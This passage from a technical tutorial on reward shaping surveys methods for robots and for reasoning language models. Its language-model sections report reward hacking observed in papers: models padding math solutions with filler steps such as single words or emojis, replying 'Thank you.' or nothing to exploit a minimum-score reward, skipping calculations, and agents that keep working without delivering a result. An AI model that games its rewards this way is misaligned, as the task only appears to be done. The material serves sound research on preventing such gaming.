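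Dropping the distance reward did not solve the problem. Trott and colleagues tried two methods designed for outcome rewards alone. One relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the agent ended up, and the other gives a bonus for surprising observations. In the two-dimensional maze, each method found the goal in one of five runs.

Their own method, Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts from the same start to the same goal and uses the end point of each as a place for the other to avoid. An attempt that fails gets

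min(0, −distance to the goal + distance to the other attempt's end point).

If both attempts in the wall example end at the wall, the distance between them is zero and each gets −3. If one ends at the wall and the other in the doorway, they are 4 meters apart, so the doorway attempt gets −5 + 4 = −1. This is better than the −3 each attempt gets when both end at the wall, whereas the plain distance reward scores the doorway (−5) below the wall (−3). In the second case, the wall attempt would get 0, but the method normally leaves the attempt closer to the goal out of training unless it reached the goal or the two ended close together. When one attempt succeeds, the other's distances to the goal and to the successful attempt are equal and cancel, so a failure gets 0 and a success gets 1. The shaping therefore disappears as the agent learns the task.

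With this method, the agent solved the two-dimensional maze in all five runs and also learned the U-shaped maze. Five runs is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain the difference between five successes and none.

Two further tasks show that an accurate measure can still keep an agent from learning. In one, the agent moved around a 13 × 13 grid and switched pixels on or off to copy a picture, with the number of wrong pixels as the distance. It could finish the picture without ever increasing that distance. But an untrained agent switches pixels at random, and most of those switches are mistakes. If the picture had 20 pixels on, 88 percent of random first switches would be wrong. The agent soon learned not to switch pixels at all. In a Minecraft building task with the same kind of reward, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Sibling Rivalry solved the picture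 task and reached high accuracy in Minecraft.

In both tasks, the penalty for early mistakes discouraged the agents. A map would not have helped, because the distance was already correct. A best-so-far reward would have removed the penalty, but it would also have given the agents no reason to undo a mistake.

To use Sibling Rivalry, the designer must be able to restart the task from the same position, which is easy in a simulator but often laborious with a real robot. The method also has a setting for how close two attempts must end before both count. Trott and colleagues found that success depended heavily on choosing this setting well in U-shaped mazes with very long arms, where almost every point on the way is farther from the goal than the dead end.

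### Oscillation under a path-length reward

Rewarding reductions in path length removes the trap at the wall, but the agent may still wander. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Think before Go*, trained a robot to find the place shown in a photograph, using only its camera. On each step it could move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees or stop. The simulator rewarded it for each meter it cut from the path to the goal, subtracted 0.01 per step, and added up to 10 for finishing in the right place and facing the right way.

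They report that this reward left the agent prone to short oscillations and backtracking, especially after a wrong turn or in an ambiguous corridor. They attribute this to the distance term, which depends only on the latest step and does not explicitly penalize redundant movement. The agent isn't farming the reward, since a signed reward cancels over a round trip, but the penalty for a round trip is also very small. Stepping forward, turning round, stepping back and turning round again takes 14 steps and lowers the total reward by 0.14, compared with a reward of 10. The agent also can't see the map used to compute the reward, so it has to guess at an unfamiliar junction.

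One of the two parts of their remedy is a penalty proportional to the distance traveled. If its weight is w, a meter of direct progress adds 1 − w to the reward and a meter of retreat subtracts 1 + w, so retreating loses more reward than advancing gains. Li and colleagues warn that "doing nothing" can become attractive early in training, and they switch the penalties on only after the agent has learned to head for the goal with the original reward.

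The other part is a penalty for returning to a 25 cm cell that the agent has already visited. Their main text describes it as a running count that can only grow, so every return is penalized. The formula in their appendix instead uses the change in the current step's penalty, so entering a new cell would cancel the penalty, and a long spell of wandering among old cells would be penalized no more than a single step there. A designer who copies the idea should use the running count, although it still penalizes an agent for turning on the spot to look around, because the agent stays in a visited cell.

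| Reward | Success rate | Success weighted by path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.4% | 66.2% |
| With distance-traveled penalty | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| With revisit penalty | 91.6% | 70.6% |
| With both | 94.0% | 71.2% |

The efficiency score counts each success in proportion to how close the robot's path was to the shortest one. With both penalties, it rose by 5 points, so the robot took more direct routes. The success rate rose by only 0.6 points, or about 27 of the 4,200 test episodes. Each penalty on its own lowered the success rate by nearly 2 points, so a designer who adds only one should check that the agent still reaches its goal.

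### Learning a progress score from video

Progress in folding a shirt is harder to measure than distance on a map. A designer could write a formula for one garment, but it would need the positions of the sleeves and hems, which a real robot has to work out from camera images. In 2025 and 2026, many robotics researchers instead trained models to estimate from video how much of a task a robot has completed. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work.

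The simplest way to train such a model is to treat elapsed time as progress. The researcher takes a video of a successful attempt and labels each frame with the fraction of the video that has elapsed, so a frame halfway through gets 0.5. The model learns to predict this number from the images and a description of the task. Researchers can compute these labels automatically for thousands of hours of video.

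Labels based on elapsed time rise whether or not the robot achieves anything. A robot that spends ten seconds trying to line up a plug gets the same increase as one that spends ten seconds inserting it. Researchers can reduce the problem by marking when each stage of a task ends and spreading the labels evenly within stages. Some researchers instead ask people or models which of two images shows more progress, since comparisons are easier to make than numerical estimates. But comparisons only rank the images, and the researcher still has to convert the ranking into numbers before using it as a reward.

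Models trained only on successes have no examples of failure to learn from, so some researchers reverse successful videos to imitate setbacks or repeat frames to imitate delays. But a reversed video of a robot picking up a cup shows the robot putting the cup down neatly, rather than the cup slipping out of its grip and rolling away.

Even a well-trained model can't always judge progress from one image. In an example from the survey by Zhang and colleagues, a robot has to pick up several objects in turn, and its first and second grasps may look almost identical. Similarly, a closed drawer looks the same whether or not the robot has put a bowl inside. As with caps, the history matters, but here the scoring model needs it. Many models receive a few recent frames, but these don't help if the important event happened a minute ago. The survey recommends that future models explicitly record which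 subtasks the robot has completed, still has to do, or has undone.

The designer can reward changes in the model's score or new highs, as with distance, or use the score as the potential in potential-based shaping. Giving the score itself as the reward at every step brings back the risk that the agent will loiter in high-scoring states.

Speed also affects the choice, because the robot may need several scores a second. In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured 0.16 seconds per score for their small model and about 42 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, a large general model they prompted twice per score. Scoring one recording of almost six minutes with GPT-6, at one frame a second, would have cost about $38.

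### What the score should do after a setback

Three systems from 2026 measure progress in different ways. Each combines a source of training labels with a rule for when the robot loses progress.

In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) kept the clock labels for smooth successful runs and added real failures. Suppose a robot lifts a cup toward a shelf and drops it. Its progress is clearly lower than just before the drop, but nobody can say by exactly how much. Annotators, helped by a language model, marked events like this in a collection drawn from about 100,000 robot recordings. Training penalizes the model unless it scores the dropped cup lower than the cup before the fall and, if the robot picks it up again, lower than the cup after recovery. Other comparisons teach the model to keep its score level while the robot is stuck.

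An ablation shows why the model needs both kinds of label. When Nie and colleagues continued training with comparisons alone, the model put more setbacks in the right order, but its scores varied by only 0.002 within a typical run, which made them almost useless as rewards. With clock labels as well, the scores varied by 0.51. Robots trained with both kinds of label succeeded 36.7 percent of the time on four simulated tasks, averaged over the course of training, compared with 19.6 percent with clock labels alone. The combined model's scores were still far from reliable, satisfying only 54 percent of the comparisons on 46 failed runs held out for testing, up from 42 percent with clock labels alone.

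*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs only one successful demonstration of the task. It uses a model trained on ordinary videos to judge whether two short clips show the same stage of a movement. The training examples that should not match included reversed clips. During reinforcement learning, the system compares the robot's last few frames with every clip in the demonstration and finds the best match. If the match is good enough and lies further along in the demonstration than any earlier match, the robot gets a reward of 1. Otherwise it gets nothing, and its recorded progress does not change.

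This is a best-so-far reward, but each new high adds the same amount. A robot that advances from 10 to 50 percent in a single match earns 1, while one that makes 40 matches along the way earns 40. The length of the demonstration limits the total, so the robot can't keep collecting reward indefinitely. It can still earn more by following the demonstration closely than by finding a shortcut. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that repetitive tasks are difficult. If a task includes two similar grasps, the first might match the later clip, and the robot would get no reward for the work in between.

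Grana divides a task into a list of subtasks written in ordinary language. For each moment, the model picks the subtask that the robot has not yet finished and estimates progress within it. If the robot has completed k of K subtasks and a fraction p of the next one, its score is

(k + p)/K.

In an airplane assembly task with nine subtasks, the robot drops a screw after finishing six subtasks and 88 percent of the seventh. The training label falls from 6.88/9 to 6/9, so the robot keeps credit only for the finished subtasks, including attaching the wing. It then picks up a drill and carries it to the empty hole, but the label stays at 6/9 because this movement makes no progress on the screw.

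Annotators mark where each subtask ends and which stretches went badly, and a fixed rule calculates the score. Annotating this way took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 for entering scores directly, and reviewers accepted more of the results.

The formula assumes that completed subtasks stay completed, so a wing that falls off later causes an error unless the model selects the wing subtask again. Choosing the wrong subtask can also shift the score by a whole subtask or more. On a car assembly task not included in its training, Grana chose the correct subtask 69 percent of the time, and its typical error was 1.4 subtasks. After training on 15 labeled examples of that task, it chose correctly 95 percent of the time, and its typical error fell to 0.4 subtasks.

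| | Event2Reward | RARM | Grana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for a new task | About ten example runs, with setbacks marked | One successful demonstration | A list of subtasks, plus labeled examples for long tasks |
| Score after a setback | Should fall, by an amount the model learns | Stays at its previous high | Should fall to the start of the current subtask |
| Use in training | Potential-based shaping plus an outcome reward | 1 for each new high, plus an outcome reward | Plain differences, or weights for imitating recorded actions |
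| What the model sees | Start image and a short history | The last few frames | Eight moments, which may include later ones |

Grana can use later frames to evaluate earlier parts of a recording. This suits learning from stored data, which is how Cao and colleagues trained their robots.

### What robots learned from the scores

Nie and colleagues tested Event2Reward on 40 simulated household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The average success rate was 62.5 percent, compared with 44.4 percent for the outcome reward alone. They also trained real robots for 30 minutes per run. On three tasks that required precise insertion, such as plugging in a cable, the success rate was 60.0 percent with Event2Reward, 37.8 percent with the rival progress model Robometer, and 23.3 percent with the outcome reward alone.

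Yang and colleagues tested RARM on four real-world tasks, with 30 trials each after 90 practice runs. The largest gain was in folding clothes, where the robot succeeded 25 times with RARM and 7 times with the outcome reward alone. Full folds almost never happened by chance, so the outcome reward gave the robot very little to learn from, while RARM could also reward partial folds.

The evidence for Grana's effect on robots is weaker. Cao and colleagues used its scores to decide which recorded actions a robot should imitate. On airplane assembly, the robot succeeded in 7 of 12 trials with the scores and 5 of 12 without them. In a second round, it succeeded 9 times with the scores and 6 times without them. All of their training comparisons favor Grana over the best alternative, but only by two or three trials each. The clearest result, which did not involve training, came from a tractor assembly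 task. A robot that used Grana to choose among predicted outcomes when it got stuck completed 9 of 10 assemblies, compared with 2 of 10 without it.

Results from the three papers show that a poor progress score can be worse than none. In one group of ten LIBERO tasks, robots trained with Robometer succeeded 56.4 percent of the time, while those trained with only the outcome reward succeeded 66.4 percent of the time. In RARM's tests, a robot learning to pass an object from one hand to the other succeeded in 5 of 30 trials with Robometer and 14 of 30 with the outcome reward alone. The papers use different robots, tasks and learning methods, so their results don't show which system is best.

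### When the agent finds false progress

During reinforcement learning, a robot tries many movements that nobody demonstrated, and some will lead to states that the progress model scores too highly. If one of these states earns a high reward, the robot learns to return to it.

Yang and colleagues compared several models on one successful and one failed attempt at folding a cloth. For each model, they added 1 to the total reward whenever the model's score reached a new high. With four existing models, the failed attempt earned between 82 and 97 percent as much as the successful one. Such a reward would give a robot little incentive to succeed beyond what the outcome reward provides.

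Suppose a robot has completed 0.3 of a task, but the model estimates 0.9 when the gripper hides the part from the camera. The table shows what the robot earns under three rewards with a weight of 1 and no discounting.

| Reward | Entering the false state | Each further step there | Leaving it | Real progress from 0.3 to 0.9 afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at every step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.9 per step |
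| Signed progress | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Best-so-far progress | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Signed and best-so-far rewards both limit the gain to 0.6, however long the robot stays in the false state. A total cap would also limit the gain. None of these methods corrects the score, so the robot still gets a reward for hiding the part. An outcome reward of 10 would outweigh 0.6 for a robot that succeeded often, but a robot early in training that almost never succeeds may learn to hide the part instead.

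With a best-so-far reward or a cap, a robot that has already received the 0.6 gets no reward for the real progress between 0.3 and 0.9, so a single false reading early in an episode can remove the guidance for most of the task. A signed reward subtracts the 0.6 when the robot moves on, then gives it again for the real progress. A designer who expects a noisy score therefore has a reason to prefer signed rewards, or to filter the score before recording a new high.

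### Withholding reward when the score is doubtful

RARM filters its score with a confidence gate. Before training, the system compares the demonstration's clips with one another to find how strong a genuine match should be at each point. If the robot's best match is weaker than that, its recorded progress doesn't change and it gets no reward. The designers found that a failing robot usually stopped matching any part of the demonstration well, and seldom clearly matched an earlier stage.

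In the cloth example, the gate reduced the failed attempt's reward from 1.89 times that of the successful attempt to half of it. For this pair of attempts, then, the reward favored success only with the gate. In training on two simulated tasks, removing the gate lowered success, and so did making it too strict, because a strict gate also rejects real progress.

Tan and colleagues use a different check in Robo-Dopamine. Their model estimates how far the robot has moved between two states, relative to the distance left. Progress from 0.5 to 0.75 covers half of what remains, so it counts as 0.5. For a setback, the model divides by the progress made so far, so falling from 0.5 to 0.25 counts as −0.5. These relative steps keep the running score between 0 and 1, even after many small errors.

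The model can estimate the current score by adding up steps, by comparing the current state with the start, or by comparing it with an image of the finished task. Tan and colleagues normally average the three estimates. On three real tasks, the robots succeeded in 85.0 percent of trials with the average and in 62.5 to 70.0 percent with a single estimate.

For unfamiliar states, they add an optional consistency check. In states like those in its training data, the estimate from the start (F) and the estimate from the goal (B) tend to agree. In unfamiliar states they often diverge. The check calculates a weight

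w = exp(−α × (|B − F| / average of B and F)²),

where α sets how strict it is. The system then multiplies each change in the score by w. If F is 0.58 and B is 0.62, w is almost 1. If F is 0.3 and B is 0.9, the average is the same, but with α = 1 the weight falls to 0.37.

One weakness of the formula is that it slows a doubtful change without blocking it. At each step, the system moves its running score w/2 of the way toward the average of F and B. With a weight of 0.37, a robot that stayed in the doubtful state would close 87 percent of the gap in ten steps. A larger α would make the robot wait longer. RARM's gate avoids this problem because a match that is too weak earns nothing, however often the robot repeats it.

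The check is also weak near the end of the task. Dividing by the average makes it strict when progress is low and lenient when progress is high. Tan and colleagues chose this because they consider precise guidance most important at the start. But when the average is 0.9, the two estimates can differ by at most 0.2, and with α = 1 the weight stays above 0.95. The check would therefore barely reduce the weight for a nearly finished assembly that only looks complete, and in this system a high enough score also triggers the outcome reward.

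Both methods can detect only the model's uncertainty. If the model is confidently wrong, a bad match passes RARM's gate, and Robo-Dopamine's two estimates can both be wrong in the same way because they come from the same model. To correct such an error, the designer has to find the state that the model scores too highly and train the model on it, as Event2Reward does with dropped cups and other recorded failures.

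## Applying caps and differences to language models that reason in steps

A language model that solves a math problem in writing also works toward a goal in steps. Each line of reasoning is an action, the text so far is the state, and the model receives the outcome reward at the end if its answer is right. If designers also reward individual steps, they face the same problem as with the robot beside its goal, because the model may collect rewards for steps that bring it no closer to an answer.

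### Scoring each step

A process reward model is a second model that reads a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step, often between 0 and 1. An outcome reward model scores only the complete solution. Both are useful for choosing among finished solutions, for example by generating many and keeping the one with the best score. Process reward models have a weaker record as a source of reward during training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) survey the field in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* and conclude that the advantage of using process reward models in training is unclear, and that these models can suffer from severe reward hacking.

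The way researchers label the training data helps to explain this. Some pay people to mark each step as right or wrong. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used a cheaper method. They had a language model continue each partial solution eight times, and labeled the latest step correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A scoring model trained on these labels estimates whether the problem can still be solved from the current step. Repeating a correct line leaves the problem as solvable as before, so the copy can score as well as the original.

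### Why adding up the scores rewards padding

The usual training objective adds up the step scores (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*). If every score is positive, every extra step raises the return, so a language model can loiter by padding its solution. Training on written reasoning often does not discount later rewards, so padding can keep raising the return until the solution reaches its maximum length.

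Suppose a model solves a problem in four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, a total of 3.2. Gao and colleagues gave a right answer a weight of 5 and the step scores a weight of 1, so the solution earns 8.2. If the model repeats the second step six more times, it earns 13.0. With seven extra copies of that step, even a wrong answer with the same step scores would earn 8.8, more than the short, correct solution.

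Gao and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on math problems. Its solutions grew longer and split into more and more steps, some just a single word or an emoji. In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. The steps of the actual solution scored above 0.9, while later ones such as "ready" and "nothing" scored only 0.12 or 0.13. But those scores were still positive, and the solution's total return reached 146.42.

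Besides padding its solutions, a model can exploit a summed reward by avoiding steps that tend to score badly. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model that could also give negative scores. In their example, a solution began with three steps describing what the model was about to do, followed by six steps of calculation, some of them wrong. The introductory steps scored well and the wrong calculations scored badly. Training on the sum therefore made introductions more likely and calculations less likely, and the model learned to describe how it would solve a problem without doing the calculations.

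### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to keep the total bounded. Let rₖ be the process reward model's score for step k of a solution with K steps. The first method, Clip, uses a threshold η and replaces each score with

min(rₖ − η, 0).

Subtracting the threshold from each capped reward makes every reward zero or negative, so the total can never exceed zero. A per-step cap alone would not limit the total. Steps that score above the threshold earn nothing, and steps that score below it reduce the total.

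The other method, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

- for every step before the last two, rₖ − rₖ₊₁
- for the last step but one, rₖ
- for the last step, 0, since the success reward already covers it.

The table applies both to the padded solution, with η = 0.85.

| Step | Raw score | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Step 2 | 0.8 | −0.05 | 0 |
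| Six copies of step 2 | 0.8 each | −0.05 each | 0 for the first five, 0.2 for the last |
| Step 3 | 0.6 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Step 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total with the copies** | **8.0** | **−0.60** | **0.9** |
| **Total without the copies** | **3.2** | **−0.30** | **0.9** |

Under Clip, the copies of step 2 double the penalty because step 2 scores slightly below the threshold. Copies of step 1 would have added no penalty. Clip also penalizes genuine steps that score below the threshold, which creates an incentive to write fewer steps when the model is uncertain.

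Under Delta, the copies do not change the total, because the differences between scores always telescope to the first step's score, here 0.9. Delta subtracts in the opposite direction from a signed progress reward. When the score falls from 0.9 at step 1 to 0.8 at step 2, a signed reward would subtract 0.1 at step 2, whereas Delta adds 0.1 at step 1. Delta bounds the return but does not reward improvement. A solution that climbs from 0.5 to 0.95 gets a total of 0.5, while one that falls from 0.95 to 0.5 gets 0.95.

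Delta can still guide the model, because the learning algorithm credits each step with the rewards from that step onward. Gao and colleagues prove that under Delta these rewards add up to the step's own score plus the success reward. A good step therefore gets more credit than a bad one in the same place, and the scores of later steps cannot add to that credit.

This result also means that, at each point, the model has a small incentive to write another easy step before it does anything difficult or finishes. In the example, a copy of step 2 gets credit of 0.8 plus the success reward, the harder step 3 gets 0.6 plus the success reward, and the last step gets the success reward alone. The incentive never exceeds the value of one score, so a large enough success reward can outweigh it if padding makes right answers less likely. Applying Clip first removes most of the incentive, because an easy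 step then gets about zero, the same as finishing.

Gao and colleagues also tested the rewards on a correct solution that they padded by adding empty steps such as "Step done", repeating a step from the middle, or repeating the final sentence. With raw scores, the first two kinds of padding raised the return far above that of the original. Clip and Delta both kept the return bounded. Two common alternatives, a penalty that grew with each step and dividing the scores by the number of steps, did not work reliably. The penalty still left high returns for empty steps and repeated middle steps, and both methods favored the padded solution when the final sentence was repeated enough times.

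### A small gain over the success reward

The table shows how Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct performed on the test set of MATH, a collection of competition math problems, after training with each reward. In the first column, the model always chose the most probable next word, and in the second, it sampled each word from its predicted probabilities.

| Reward | Most probable answer | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
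| Before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Success reward alone | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With raw step scores | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Training on raw step scores made the model much worse. The reported accuracy of 11.16 percent is from the end of the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell after that. The study's clearest result is that Clip and Delta prevented this collapse.

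Their advantage over the success reward alone is much smaller. In the first column, Clip alone scored slightly lower than the success reward, Delta alone scored 0.10 percentage points higher (five of the 5,000 test problems), and the two together scored 0.86 points higher (43 problems). Each figure varies by chance by about 0.65 points, depending on which problems the test happens to contain, and the table doesn't show how much results vary across training runs.

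Results from other models make a real gain more plausible. Gao and colleagues trained six models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. When answers were sampled randomly, adding Clip and Delta to the success reward improved all six models' scores on MATH, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. When the models gave their most probable answer, five improved by 0.2 to 0.9 points and the sixth got 0.4 points worse. Step scores are thus a modest addition when final answers can be checked automatically, and they carry a serious risk if left unbounded.

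### Taking the worst step instead of the sum

Cheng and colleagues bounded the return differently, using the lowest score in the solution instead of the sum. In the four-step example this is 0.6, with or without the copies. Every step up to the worst one gets that value, and later steps get nothing. They reasoned that a single wrong step is enough to spoil a proof or calculation, and that people who use process reward models to choose among finished solutions already tend to compare each solution's lowest score.

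With the sum, training of a 7-billion-parameter math model collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the model's average score across five benchmarks was around 30, below its starting score of 39.5. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates and the average reached 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 reached with rewards from checked answers alone.

But a model can also exploit the minimum, since a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score. At about update 270, the model began to give replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step without using the text that follows, so it gave these replies high scores even though they contained no solution. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on step scores alone. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to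 53.3. Most of that gain came from one small benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0 to 82.5 percent, so the size of the improvement is less certain than the gain in stability.

### Wrong answers that still rank first

Bounding the total does not guarantee that a right answer earns more than a wrong one. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, using an existing dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions. Each line of reasoning is labelled 1 if good and −1 if poor, and a right answer earns 1. They calculated the total reward for every solution and found the highest-scoring ones for each question.

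With these numbers, Delta can give a wrong solution a higher reward than a right one. A wrong solution with a good opening line gets 1 + 0 = 1, while a right one with a poor opening line gets −1 + 1 = 0. Percentages of solutions in the table are of the whole dataset.

| Reward | Right, ranked best | Right, not ranked best | Wrong, ranked best | Wrong, not ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
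| Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| Either correction | 52.2 | 0 | 0 | 47.8 |

Delta produces many more ties for first place than the raw sum, which makes its 13.5 percent look worse than the raw sum's 3.2 percent. Of the solutions that ranked best, about 21 percent were wrong under Delta, compared with 30 percent under the raw sum.

Many of Delta's errors may also be harmless. Only 0.6 percent of solutions were right answers that lost first place because a wrong answer outranked every right one. The dataset has about 15 solutions per question, so such cases can hardly account for the full 13.5 percent. Much of the rest probably comes from questions with no right answer in the data, where Delta only ranks some wrong answers above others.

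The first correction subtracts the solution's average step score from each step's score. In the four-step example the average is 0.8, so the steps get 0.1, 0, −0.2 and 0.1. These add up to zero, as they do for any solution. The total reward then depends only on whether the answer is right, but good steps within a solution still earn more than poor ones. Adding copies of step 2 changes nothing in this example because each copy's score equals the average.

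The second correction changes the rewards only when they would rank solutions in the wrong order. It compares each solution's step rewards with those the best solution could collect from the same point. Suppose the best solution's labels add up to 4, so its total is 5 with the success reward of 1. If a long wrong solution has labels that add up to 9, the correction lowers its rewards until the total is just below 5. If a right solution has labels that add up to only 2, the correction raises its rewards until the total is also 5. This keeps more of the original scores, but it requires an estimate of the best solution's total, which may be poor while the model seldom finds right answers.

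Both corrections extend earlier work on potential-based shaping, and Forbes and colleagues prove that neither changes which answers are best. The zeros in the table confirm the algebra, but the test only rescored existing solutions. It did not train a model, so it gives no evidence on whether the corrected rewards help a model learn faster than the success reward alone.

### Bounding a single score from human preferences

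Many tasks for language models, such as giving advice, have no answer that a program can check. For these tasks, developers train a reward model on pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer. The reward model gives each complete response a single score, with no upper limit. Past a certain point, the language model can raise this score with responses that are no better, or even much worse.

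Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, bound the score by comparing it with the score of a reference response to the same request:

reward = 1/(1 + e^−(score − reference score)).

This function, called a sigmoid, gives 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as the new response's lead grows. A lead of 2 gives 0.88, a lead of 4 gives 0.98 and a lead of 6 gives 0.998. The first two points of lead add 0.38, but going from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. The result is also the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response.

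Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning and had another language model compare its responses from before and after the training. The table shows how often the later responses won, after adjusting for length.

| Reward | End of training | Best point during training |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to a moving range | 0.0% | 70.6% |
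| Rescaled between lowest and highest score so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Sigmoid of the lead over a reference | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The sigmoid kept the model from deteriorating after its peak, which matters because a developer may not know when to stop training. It did not improve the peak itself. The clipped reward failed even though it always had a limit. That limit was the average score so far plus one standard deviation, so it could rise as the model found ways to raise its scores. A fixed limit of 5 reduced the hacking.

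Bounding a single score with a sigmoid solves a different problem from capping a sum of rewards. Each response gets only one preference score, so the model cannot collect more scores by repeating itself. However, training may push the model toward extreme scores, where the reward model is unreliable, and the sigmoid limits the extra reward for reaching them. Applied to every step of a solution, the sigmoid would limit the reward for each step but not the total, so it would not stop the model from padding the solution with extra steps.

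The sigmoid also keeps responses to a given request in the same order. A badly mistaken reward model therefore still gives the highest reward to the same bad response, although the incentive to move toward it is weaker. Fu and colleagues accept that hacking may be unavoidable with long enough training. They also saw no hacking with a learning algorithm that does not train a critic, even when the scores had no bound, so the benefit of the sigmoid depends on the learning algorithm.

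### Agents that keep working and never deliver

Language models now also work as agents that use software over dozens of turns, and these agents can loiter by continuing to work without finishing the task. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit movie trailers. Another model judged each turn, for instance on whether the agent had inspected the footage sensibly. With the outcome reward alone, the agent averaged 52 tool calls per task and ran out of its allowance in 0.3 percent of attempts. With the judge's scores added at a fixed weight, it averaged 166 calls and ran out in 44.1 percent. It kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result, while the judge's scores continued to rise.

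A cap on the total might not have prevented this, because the training method compared each turn's score only with the scores of other attempts at the same turn, so extra turns did not increase the total. But the judge scored careful inspection well at every turn, and the step scores did not favor finishing. Zhao and colleagues got better results by reducing the weight of the step scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50. The share of attempts that ran out fell to 6.2 percent, and the average quality score was 0.447, against 0.334 with the fixed weight and 0.413 with the outcome reward alone. Almost all the advantage over the outcome reward came from the longest type of task.

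### Rewarding checks that the agent has passed

When a program can verify the result, a designer can reward progress without a judge. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, provide the strongest evidence so far for progress rewards in language-model agents. They use tasks that come with a list of automatic checks. For a request to move a wake-up alarm to 6:00 and switch off two others, there are three checks, one for each alarm. Normally the checks run once, at the end. ProCredit runs them after every turn and pays

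0.5 × (share of checks passed now − share passed before).

This is a signed progress reward. Reading the list of alarms earns nothing, however often the agent does it. Setting one alarm correctly earns 0.167, and undoing that change subtracts the same amount. An agent that passes all three checks earns 0.5 in progress and 1 for success, while one that forgets the last alarm earns 0.33.

The total includes the final progress, which strict potential-based shaping would subtract. Ma and colleagues keep it deliberately, because their algorithm makes eight attempts at each task and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. Keeping the final progress lets the algorithm rank the attempts even when all eight fail. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the attempts differed in progress in 55 percent of the groups where every attempt failed.

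A success always earns at least 1 more than a failure on the same task, so if some policy can complete the task every time, the best policies are the same as with the outcome reward alone. When success is uncertain, the agent is again biased towards safe partial results. An agent that has passed 90 percent of the checks can stop and keep 0.45. If trying to finish meant risking all of that progress, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above 30 percent.

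The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, averaged over three training runs. The columns are three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, in billions of parameters.

| Reward | 4 | 9 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, same basic algorithm | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Outcome only, best of four algorithms | 67.5 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Outcome plus final progress | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
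| ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| ProCredit with γ = 0.95 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |

ProCredit did best at every model size, and also on a harder test with unfamiliar apps. In a second environment, it beat the basic outcome-only method by 2 to 4 points, though on only 21 test tasks. Its advantage over the best outcome-only algorithm shrank from 4.1 points for the smallest model to 0.2 for the largest. Ma and colleagues suggest that larger models fail less often, which leaves less for a progress reward to add.

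The gain came from crediting progress to the right turn. Adding final progress to the total score did not reliably help. In ProCredit, each turn's credit includes the success reward and the progress still to come, but not progress already made, so an agent that sets two alarms and then announces that it has finished gets less credit for the announcement than for setting the alarms.

Discounting hurt performance the most. In the corridor, the discount gave the agent a reason to finish promptly. Here, a discount of 0.95 reduced the later rewards credited to earlier turns by 5 percent for each additional turn, whether or not the task needed that turn. The agents learned to take fewer turns and lost accuracy, mainly on medium and hard tasks. On the hardest tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model went from 31 turns to 24, and its success rate fell from 19.4 to 9.8 percent.

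Some developers reward speed directly. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes training agents with process rewards, a performance reward and a reward for completing the task quickly relative to a baseline. Like a step cost, the speed reward discourages loitering. ProCredit's results suggest keeping it small enough that an agent still takes the turns a hard task requires.

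## Testing a shaped reward before and after training

Adding up rewards by hand takes much less effort than training an agent, so it should come first. It exposes many of the faults that make an agent loiter or farm rewards. Finding the rest requires training logs and a final evaluation that excludes the shaping reward.

### Write out the behaviors and add up the rewards

The designer first lists things the agent might do, including ways of failing, and calculates the return for each. The table shows these returns for the corridor, where the outcome reward is 10 and γ is 0.99. The proximity reward is 0.2 per step on the square beside the goal, the progress rewards are 0.5 per square, and the capped reward is the same proximity reward with a budget of 2.

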